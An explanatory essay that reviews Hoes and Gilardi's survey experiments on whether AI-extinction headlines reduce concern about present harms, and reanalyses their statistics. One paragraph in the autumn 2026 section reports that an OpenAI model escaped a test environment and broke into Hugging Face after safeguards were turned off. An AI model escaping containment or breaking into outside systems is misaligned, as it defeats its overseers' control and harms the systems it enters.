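# Does talk of AI extinction distract from present harms? The survey experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

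## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of warnings about AI and human extinction often argue that these warnings distract from harms AI already causes. In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of that argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that headlines about catastrophe made people more confident that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or job loss.

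Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to such an outcome. In the first, people misuse AI, for instance to design a deadly pathogen, or have accidents with it. In the second, which the literature discusses more, an AI system far more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and nobody can stop it.

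Immediate harms are the ones AI causes now, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. Some of the best-documented cases involve face recognition. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that such systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time and white men 0.8 percent of the time, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). In 2023, after a false match, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours.

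Many people worry about both extinction and present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about the technology's dangers, told Rolling Stone India that he considers a takeover by smarter machines the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently." The idea that worrying about one distracts from the other became common in public debate over a few months of 2023.

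### How the two concerns became rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. The letter cited a paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported.

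On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many academics. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harm people already feel as well. But extinction is the only AI risk mentioned in the statement, which circulated more widely than the press release.

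Critics replied within days. At RightsCon, a digital rights conference, Gebru called talk of existential risk "a diversion tactic" and pointed out that the people engaging in it had put billions of dollars into AI companies. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, also quoted Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who asked "Whose extinction?" and found the warnings a bit cynical when marginalised people were already suffering harm.

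Later in June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added two complaints. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation, leaving other communities out.

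In August the sociologist Alex Hanna and Bender made the case to a wider readership in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They wrote that corporate labs publish poor research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that the voluntary promises companies made to President Biden that summer were toothless.

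### The argument, premise by premise

These were opinion pieces and conference remarks, and none of them sets the reasoning out in steps. Swoboda and colleagues did that for them. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks;
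- it leads politicians to aim their legislation at AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises.

For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk is what causes it, and whether it would pull anyone away from present harms. Investment is a good example of how the steps can come apart. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does, and extra money could pay for work on current problems too. Their verdict on the whole argument is that its claims are "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction is possible. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause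 letter. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it is not a neutral address.)

All four effects concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, whereas Hoes and Gilardi measured what ordinary newspaper readers worry about. "Distraction" covers several different claims that need different evidence.

### What might run short

One version of the claim is that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a 2024 article in BMJ by a group of ethicists, argues that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes misinformation and invasions of privacy look trifling by comparison. If so, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms as less serious than similar people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. A survey experiment can test it by randomly assigning respondents to see different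 material and then comparing their answers.

Talk of extinction might also crowd present harms out of the news. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's complaint that worry about AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". If he is right, stories about biased software should become rarer or less prominent as stories about extinction multiply. One could check this by counting articles over time, but not with a survey experiment. In an experiment the researchers choose which headlines participants see, so a headline about extinction doesn't take space from one about a wrongful arrest.

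Another version of the claim concerns the time and money of legislators, funders and researchers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argues that, because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should give most of their energy to more urgent risks while still working to understand the existential one. If this version is right, warnings about extinction have led to fewer bills, investigations and grants directed at immediate harms than there would otherwise have been. The relevant evidence is in legislative records and budgets, but it is hard to use because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the warnings.

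It may seem obvious that if one cause gets more, its neighbour gets less. Häggström, a mathematician who has moved into AI risk, shows why it isn't. Call the attention that goes to existential risk A and the attention that goes to immediate harms B, and let C be their sum, the attention society gives to AI's consequences as a whole. Then

change in B = change in C − change in A.

If the total attention paid to AI risk is fixed, any attention that extinction gains is lost to present harms. But alarm about extinction might also draw in people who had ignored the subject, which would increase the total. If the total grows by more than attention to extinction does, present harms get more attention too. Whether talk of extinction raises or lowers attention to present harms is therefore an empirical question, and Häggström thinks the critics have been much too certain of the answer. There can still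 be a real trade-off in particular cases. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning training data of bias and toxicity, which deserves priority on some views of AI risk and does little good on others.

The remaining version of the claim is about motive. According to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023), the former Google researcher Meredith Whittaker suspected an attempt to divert the world's attention from harms such as bias and disinformation. Bender was still making the charge in May 2026. In remarks that appear in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she said companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental damage and the exploited labour. If companies welcome talk of extinction because it spares them scrutiny, they should bring it up when scrutiny of their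 present conduct increases, and they should prefer rules that bind only future systems. Lobbying records and internal documents could show whether they do.

Swoboda and colleagues think this would be a risky strategy, since a frightened public is likely to demand more regulation now. That seems right, though companies do sometimes adopt bad strategies. Motive and effect are also separate, since a company could try to distract people and fail, and attention could drift without anyone intending it. A survey experiment can show at most whether the headlines would distract the people who read them, not what executives want.

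### Allegiance, and whether the risk is real

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is very worried about extinction, doubts that most critics are thinking of scarce attention. He observes that nobody calls complaints about police incompetence a distraction from police corruption, although the two compete for the same headlines. People who care about one usually care about the other, and a scandal of either kind helps both causes. But it sounds natural to call the war on drug cartels a distraction from treating addiction, because the people who favour one tend to be political opponents of the people who favour the other. Byrnes suggests that the AI argument is like the drug example. People who act on extinction risk concede that those who warned of it were right, which raises the standing of those who gave the warning on everything else and lowers that of their critics.

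Byrnes's explanation has some merit, and it helps explain the second complaint in the Nature editorial. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, said there that letters from industry leaders draw boundaries around "who counts as an expert". Whom ministers consult affects what rules they write, so there can be good reasons to fight over standing. But the explanation is a little ungenerous to critics who simply believe that the risk is imaginary. One reader replied to Byrnes by imagining a police reformer who wakes up to find the newspapers full of stories about officers possessed by demons. The reformer would call the demons a distraction from corruption, and would be correct, whatever he thought of the people who believed in them.

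Häggström, who says he mostly sympathizes with the safety side, argues that if existential risk from AI is a "ghost story", as Whittaker called it, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if the risk is real, efforts to silence the discussion are misguided. He adds that critics of the warnings seldom explain why they consider the risk negligible.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species, he suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights. If Price is right, the burden of proof falls on critics who call talk of extinction a distraction, and they cannot meet it by showing only that extinction is unlikely.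 His principle does not require neglecting wrongful arrests, however, and he wants the same institutions to work on both problems.

This also limits what any experiment on attention can settle. Even if readers did become less worried about bias after reading about extinction, we would still need to know whether extinction is an imaginary danger or a larger one than bias.

### The argument in autumn 2026

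AI companies revived the dispute three years after the 2023 letters. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on Saturday 12 September 2026, within nine hours of one another. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had the most detailed plan, with outside evaluators working inside the labs and coordination between governments, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed a slower pace.

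Two rebuttals appeared on the Monday. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, leaves open whether the executives believe what they say. She finds the warnings suspiciously convenient because they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The warnings and the opposition did coincide, but that is weak evidence of motive, because the warnings also followed alarming events inside the industry.

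Ball's argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) is harder to answer, since he grants that many of the people giving the warnings are sincere. He complains that nobody asked the Anthropic engineer Evan Hubinger how he arrived at his estimate of a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction within a decade. He also credits Stilgoe with the point that existential claims can create a smokescreen for fraud, deepfakes and copyright violation "whether intentionally or not".

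Ball adds an argument that the 2023 replies mostly lacked, that doom talk shifts blame from companies to their software. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly sealed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many reports said the model had gone rogue. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, says instead that the company had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A reader could be just as worried as before and still blame the software instead of the firm. The episode is also hard to place in a debate that divides harms into present and speculative, because the break-in had already happened and the people warning of extinction treated it as a preview of what they feared.

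By November the complaint had a milder form. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026, *Wharton's Mollick*) that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that the subject was "stealing all the attention" from about a thousand other things. He stressed jobs, and wants policy that encourages companies to use AI to support workers rather than replace them.

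Mollick's argument is stronger because it doesn't accuse anyone of lying or call the risk a fantasy. A legislature passes few AI laws in a session, and a minister has time for only so many meetings about AI. If the people who get those meetings want to talk about future systems, the resulting law may cover only those systems and leave unchanged the software that ranks job applicants or matches faces for the police. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this could happen in principle, though they saw little sign that politicians were doing it. Lawmakers' time could go to future systems even if no voter cared less about bias and voters ranked job loss above extinction in every survey.

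## How the three experiments were designed

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people answer researchers' questionnaires for pay, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines about AI, each with the opening lines of its story. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were all about immediate harms, and the third's were all about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Participants in all four groups rated statements about AI's possible effects, including catastrophes, harms that are already happening, and benefits.

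People who seek out news about extinction probably differ from other people in age, politics and how much they worry in general, so if a poll found them less concerned about biased software, we wouldn't know why. Assigning the headlines at random should roughly cancel out these differences, which makes the headlines the likely cause of any remaining gap between the groups.

### The participants and the headlines

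Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but the samples do not represent the population in other respects. A commenter on the forum post *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, which describes a different study, called Prolific's users quite liberal and educated, and wrote that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This is weak evidence, but it fits the usual picture of such platforms. Balancing for ideology should correct much of the political lean, but not the difference in education.

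An unrepresentative sample is a poor guide to how worried Americans are on average, but it is more useful for testing whether headlines change people's minds. All the groups come from the same pool, so the estimated effect is wrong only if the headlines affect Prolific users differently from everyone else. That could happen if, for example, people with more education already have settled views about AI, since five headlines may then move them less.

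*We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) identifies four narratives in public debate, and the three kinds of headline roughly match three of them. One warns about existential risk. Another, called effective accelerationist, promotes rapid development and dismisses that risk as near zero. A third focuses on present harms and treats them as more pressing than speculative ones. The fourth, "balanced risks", is that governments should deal with both kinds of danger together. No group in the experiments read headlines of this fourth kind, or any mixture of extinction and immediate harms, which is a pity because people who follow the news see a mixture.

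Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and their lead texts and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times. Otherwise, the stories about extinction might have come mostly from tabloids and those about bias mostly from liberal broadsheets, and nobody could have told whether participants were reacting to the subject, the tone or the outlet's politics. With a single style, any difference between the groups should come from the content.

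However, critics blame the drama of catastrophe stories for the distraction, and five headlines in the same sober style may convey little of that drama. If so, the experiments would understate any distraction that more dramatic coverage causes.

It would also matter if participants knew that a chatbot had written the headlines. In two experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people rated headlines with that label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. People assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines without human help. Hoes and Gilardi don't mention a label. If there was one, it probably weakened all three sets of headlines.

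### One sitting, and a control group that read nothing

Each participant read the headlines once and took part in only one of the studies. The experiments therefore measure how a few minutes of reading affects answers in the same questionnaire. They don't show whether the effect lasts a week, or how reading about extinction every day for a year would affect someone's answers.

Longer exposure may work differently. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. The attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried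 than the public. (Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone.) Still, a shift of that size suggests that five headlines are a weak influence compared with other things that might change someone's mind. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the Zurich result, similarly suggested that the result may hold for people with a superficial familiarity with the topic, but that committed members of either camp can be strongly dismissive of the other's concerns.

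The first experiment began eight months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, so many participants must already have come across the idea of AI extinction. If the coverage in 2023 had drawn their attention away from bias and misinformation, it would have done so equally in all four groups. Comparing the groups can reveal the effect of reading five more headlines, but not the effect of that earlier coverage.

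A subtler problem is that the control group read no headlines, so it differed from the extinction group in whether people read any AI news, as well as in whether they read about extinction. Suppose reading any five stories about AI makes people more worried about AI in general and raises their ratings of immediate harms by 0.3 points, but the focus on extinction lowers those ratings by 0.3 points. The extinction group would then give the same ratings as the control group, and the experiment would miss a real distraction effect.

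Comparing them with the people who read about benefits helps a little, since both groups read five stories about AI. But cheerful stories may themselves reduce worry. A group that read five dull stories, about a chip company's new headquarters or a change of chief executive, would have better separated the effect of reading about AI at all from the effect of what the stories said.

Each group saw only one kind of headline, so stories did not compete for space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI systems as human-like, concludes that the Zurich experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but do not settle questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument and has since said he was wrong, distinguishes individual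 opinion, which the experiments measured, from the behaviour of advocacy coalitions that influence policy.

Researchers could test the critics' worry more directly by showing people a front page with stories about both AI extinction and present harms, and recording which they open. They could also ask people to divide a fixed budget between preventing catastrophe and policing biased software.

### Why there were three studies

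The studies ran within five months of one another, and Hoes and Gilardi changed the questions as they went.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| Main ratings | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
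| Statements rated in each category | One, chosen at random | One, chosen at random | All, in random order |
| Preregistered hypotheses | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| Label of the distraction hypothesis | H1a | H2 | H2 |

Study 1 relied on a rating that Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Participants read a statement describing a problem and rated how likely they thought it was that AI would cause the problem or be capable of causing it. Those two judgments can differ. Someone may be sure that AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen but think the authorities will probably prevent it, and it isn't clear whether that person should give a high or low rating. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the item mixed likelihood with impact. The wording clearly asks about likelihood. The role of impact is less obvious, though people may well give higher ratings to problems that sound more serious.

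In Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi split the item into two questions, asking respondents how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They also moved from a five-point to a ten-point scale and recruited half the sample in Britain.

Study 3 measured capability, likelihood and impact together. Hoes and Gilardi wanted to see whether the earlier results would hold up, and the first two studies had left them unsure how differently people treated the three ratings. They measured capability on both scales so that they could compare the answers with those from Study 1, and they dropped all other measures.

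They also changed how many statements people rated. In the first two studies, each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risk, one about immediate harms and one about benefits. For immediate harms, one person might therefore have rated a statement about job loss and another a statement about misinformation, and differences between the topics would have added noise to the comparison between groups. In Study 3, everyone rated all the statements in each category, which measures a person's view of the whole category more reliably.

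Because the longer list was in random order, some people in the control group would have rated several statements about AI catastrophe before they reached one about bias. They would have encountered the subject in the questionnaire even though they had seen no headlines. This may have made the control group a little more like the group that had read about extinction, and any difference between them harder to find.

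Because of these changes, Study 3 does not exactly repeat either earlier study. Any differences between its results and those of Study 2, such as the one for the impact of immediate harms, could be due to chance, the absence of British participants or the new questionnaire.

### What the ratings measure

The likelihood question asks about the next ten years, which favours immediate harms. Biased decisions and deepfakes already exist, so anyone who follows the news can be almost certain they will occur by 2034, and the blog post on the study puts their probability at 100 percent. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release for the paper, describes the catastrophe in the warnings as "far off in the future". A person who expects it in 2050 should rate it unlikely within ten years, but might still consider it the worst danger AI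 poses.

This makes the likelihood ratings a poor measure of which kind of risk people care about more. It is much less of a problem for the test of distraction, because all four groups answered with the same time horizon and the test only compares the groups with each other.

Another problem with that test is that the distraction hypothesis is about concern, and none of the three ratings measures concern directly. They cover people's beliefs about what AI could do, what will probably happen and how significant it would be, and attention can shift without those beliefs changing. Someone who reads about extinction may still believe that face recognition misidentifies people and that this is serious, and so give the same ratings as before, while thinking about it less and doing less about it. The impact rating probably comes closest to concern, since calling a harm insignificant more or less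 means that it doesn't merit much worry.

Hoes and Gilardi checked that people distinguish between the two kinds of risk. They ran a factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together, and the ratings of existential risks and of immediate harms formed separate clusters. If everyone had just one general level of alarm about AI, Hoes and Gilardi could hardly have found one concern rising at the expense of the other.

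### The 69 hypotheses and 19 outcomes

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three studies, which means that they put their hypotheses and planned analyses on public record before collecting the data. There were 69 hypotheses in total. With so many, some will appear to succeed by luck. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, that is, if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when the headlines had no effect. If none of the 69 effects were real, about three or four tests would still pass (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

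1 − 0.95^69 ≈ 0.97.

Researchers who run many tests and choose afterwards which results to report can nearly always find a statistically significant one. Preregistration makes this selection visible because anyone can compare the article with the plan. Hoes and Gilardi also report p-values adjusted upward for the number of hypotheses.

Each study had its own analysis plan, which mattered because changing the questions after seeing the results can otherwise look like searching for a measure that gives the desired answer. Hoes and Gilardi documented the changes and added a "populated" plan to the appendix. Economists have proposed this format for reporting the results of the planned analyses, including those left out of the article.

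Each plan lists the distraction hypothesis once, but the article gives seven estimates that test it, and these can differ. They measure how extinction headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, with three estimates for capability, two for likelihood and two for impact.

The experiments could also have tested whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about existential risks, since one group read about immediate harms and everyone rated existential risks. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that the published conclusion covers only the effect of extinction talk on concern about present harms, and that the reverse does not follow.

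The three ratings, applied to existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, account for nine of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured over the three studies. The other ten were:

- in Study 1, belief in conspiracies, belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI, the importance of other social issues, a ranking by impact, support for a petition for responsible AI development, and signing a petition;
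- new in Study 2, a ranking by likelihood, support for AI governance and policies, the perceived power of AI, and feelings towards AI.

The main text of the article gives no results for any of these ten, and several of them bear more closely on distraction than the ratings do. A participant can rate extinction and job loss 10 each, but in a ranking, extinction can't move up unless something else moves down. Hoes and Gilardi write that immediate harms persist as "top priorities" even when people are confronted with existential threats, and rankings would be the natural evidence for a claim about priorities.

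Signing a petition comes closest of the items on the list to taking action. Its value as a test depends on the petition's text, because people may want responsible AI development for fear of extinction, job loss, or both. The policy questions could be more revealing if they covered rules against discrimination and rules for future systems separately. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, where other researchers can check their work.

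## What the experiments found

In Study 3, participants thought AI was less capable of causing catastrophes than of causing immediate harms or bringing benefits, and they thought catastrophes were less likely than either within ten years. They rated the impact of all three about equally. Hoes and Gilardi report that even people who had just read about extinction still rated immediate harms above catastrophes on capability and likelihood.

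Hoes and Gilardi conclude that respondents are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than with existential ones, and Gilardi used nearly the same words in the University of Zurich's press release. The blog post that welcomed the paper accepted its findings on distraction but objected to this conclusion. People were bound to rate harms that already exist as more likely than a catastrophe, and those ratings don't show that they are less concerned about the catastrophe.

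The objection seems right. Most people think their house is unlikely to burn down this year and insure it anyway. Other surveys show the same gap between what people expect and what they fear. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how risky they were, on scales where a negative number means unlikely or low risk. On average, people doubted that AI would decide about our death (−33) and leaned towards expecting it to cause loneliness (+26). But they rated AI deciding about our death as riskier (51) than AI causing loneliness (40).

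Experts' answers also depend on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, asked them to rate the severity of risks within their own expertise and then to name the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them. Of 24 risks, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from specialists naming risks outside their field, but the result suggests that anyone who wants to know what concerns people should ask them directly, which Study 3 did not do.

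The equal ratings for impact are also hard to take literally, since human extinction would be a far larger event than a wave of job losses. The ten-point scale partly explains the ratings, because someone who gives job loss an 8 has only two points left for extinction. So the ratings are good evidence that people regard immediate harms as more probable and think AI is more capable of causing them, but weak evidence for the article's statement that these harms "consistently dominate public concern".

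### What the extinction headlines changed

The test of distraction is whether reading about extinction changed people's ratings, not which risk they rated higher. The table gives the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. Where the article prints a p-value as 0.00, the table has "below 0.005".

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
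|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
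| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

In the fourth row, people in Study 1 who had read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, than people who had read nothing. If the headlines had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur less than once in 200 repeats of the study. The adjusted p-value, which allows for the study's 18 hypotheses, is also very low. The distraction hypothesis predicts a minus sign in the rows on immediate harms, so a plus sign there counts against it.

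The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about the same amount in Studies 1 and 3 when both used the five-point scale. The result on the ten-point scale was weaker. The shift of 0.25 on the five-point scale is about 6 percent of the distance from 1 to 5, while the shift of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is about 3 percent of the distance from 1 to 10. These shifts are small, considering that all five headlines were about this subject. The article's text gives no estimates of how the headlines affected the perceived likelihood or impact of existential risks, so its claim that they "increase concerns for catastrophic risks" is based only on the capability results.

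Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive. Only the rise in the capability rating in Study 1 has a p-value that stays below 0.05 after the adjustment, and distraction would have lowered that rating. The headlines raised the capability rating for immediate harms nearly two-thirds as much as the rating for existential risks in Study 1, and about half as much in Study 3.

The blog post took the paper's chart to show that news about existential risk clearly increases concern about immediate risks. That goes too far, because in Study 3 none of the four increases has an adjusted p-value below 0.2. But the blogger also thought it obvious that learning a new reason to fear AI won't usually make the old reasons look less frightening, and most of the table fits that. (The seven estimates are not seven separate pieces of evidence, since four come from Study 3 and two from Study 2.)

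### The fall in Study 2

The exception is the impact rating for immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. This drop deserves a closer look because it is the largest effect the article reports on a ten-point scale, and because the impact rating probably comes closest to measuring concern.

Hoes and Gilardi call the fall a "trend", presumably because its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But a p-value of 0.051 provides almost as much evidence as one of 0.049. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, says that sorting results into significant and non-significant is arbitrary and often damaging, and urges researchers to look at all the results on a question together.

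The adjustment matters more here than the threshold. The published figures fit the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which roughly multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. If Hoes and Gilardi applied it to the 27 hypotheses in Study 2, the original p-value was about 0.051 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.002, and no other hypothesis had a smaller one. Even if the headlines had no effect, 27 independent tests would produce a p-value that small about 5 percent of the time.

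Adjustments like this guard against researchers picking out a lucky result. But the distraction hypothesis is the subject of the paper, and nobody picked it out of the 27 because of its p-value. The adjustment also makes every effect harder to establish, so it is a lenient standard for researchers who claim there is no effect. Without it, Study 2 alone would be fairly good evidence that extinction headlines make immediate harms seem less significant.

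Study 3 then produced a small rise instead. A low p-value in one study and a high one in the other doesn't establish that the studies disagree. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes this faulty inference and advises comparing the two effects directly. This comparison requires their standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically misses through chance. The article's text doesn't give them, but its coefficients and p-values are enough for a rough calculation. The results below are therefore approximations, not Hoes and Gilardi's own figures.

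A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero. For Study 3, this gives

standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.15

95 percent confidence interval ≈ 0.11 ± 0.29, or −0.18 to +0.40.

For Study 2, a p-value below 0.005 puts the estimate at least 2.81 standard errors from zero. The standard error is then at most 0.42 ÷ 2.81 ≈ 0.15, and the interval runs from about −0.71 to −0.13 or is narrower. The gap between the two studies is

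0.11 − (−0.42) = 0.53,

with a standard error of at most √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21. The gap is about two and a half times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large only a little over 1 percent of the time. That somewhat overstates the conflict, since this is the most discordant pair of results in the table and stands out for that reason. Still, it would be unwise to put the whole difference down to luck.

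Study 3 had 4,800 participants and Study 2 had 3,000, but Study 3's standard error for impact is no smaller, so its larger sample is no reason to give its result more weight.

The British half of Study 2 might explain the difference. If the Americans in Study 2 reacted as those in Study 3 did, the British ratings must have fallen by about 0.95 points to produce the average change of −0.42. That is three times the rise that the same kind of headlines produced in the capability rating for existential risks on a ten-point scale. A fall that large would be surprising, but anyone with the replication data can check for it by analysing the two countries separately.

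The number of statements is a more plausible explanation. In Study 2, people who had just read five stories about extinction had a much worse outcome in mind when they rated job loss, and might have lowered their rating from 8 to 7 to leave room for extinction higher on the scale. The control group had little to compare job loss with. Study 3's longer list of statements gave the control group the same comparison, which should have shrunk the difference between the groups.

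If so, the fall in Study 2 reflects how people use a ten-point scale more than how much they care. This would also explain why participants in that study seemed to rate immediate harms as more likely but less significant after reading the same headlines. Next to extinction, job loss looks smaller but no less probable. This is only a guess, and a critic could reasonably reply that making present harms look small beside a catastrophe is what people mean when they complain of distraction. To tell whether people care less or just use the scale differently, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the scale, such as asking people to divide a fixed budget.

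### How large a fall the data exclude

The other estimates for immediate harms are positive, and several have high p-values. A high p-value doesn't show that the headlines had no effect. The biologist Halsey explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025) that a p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so it can't measure how probable that assumption is. A study that is too small can produce a high p-value even when the effect exists. Halsey writes that around half of scientific papers report non-significant results as if they showed there was no effect.

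He recommends deciding beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter and then checking whether the confidence interval excludes it. In his example, a researcher comparing a stag's heart rate during walking and rutting treats any difference under 10 beats a minute as unimportant. If the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, the researcher can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If it extends beyond either limit, the data are inconclusive.

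The article doesn't say how large a fall would have to be to matter. By the rough calculation above, Study 3 makes a fall of more than about 0.18 points in the impact of immediate harms hard to believe. The same method gives an interval of about −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood, and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. These results are inconsistent with extinction headlines lowering any of the three ratings by half a point. They are also inconsistent with present harms losing as much as extinction gained, if the 0.31-point rise in existential capability is a fair measure of that gain. A fall of a tenth of a point remains possible.

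Study 2's result for impact differs considerably from Study 1's. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.05. The combined result is compatible with no effect on impact and with a fall of a third of a point. An average is unreliable when two studies differ this much, but leaving out either one would be worse.

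The title of the paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, is therefore too strong. In the results section, Hoes and Gilardi more carefully describe the evidence on impact as mixed and conclude that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, which classified how psychologists word nonsignificant results, accepts statements that researchers could not find an effect but counts statements that the effect does not exist as misreadings. By that standard, the title is a misreading, although the wording in the results section is acceptable.

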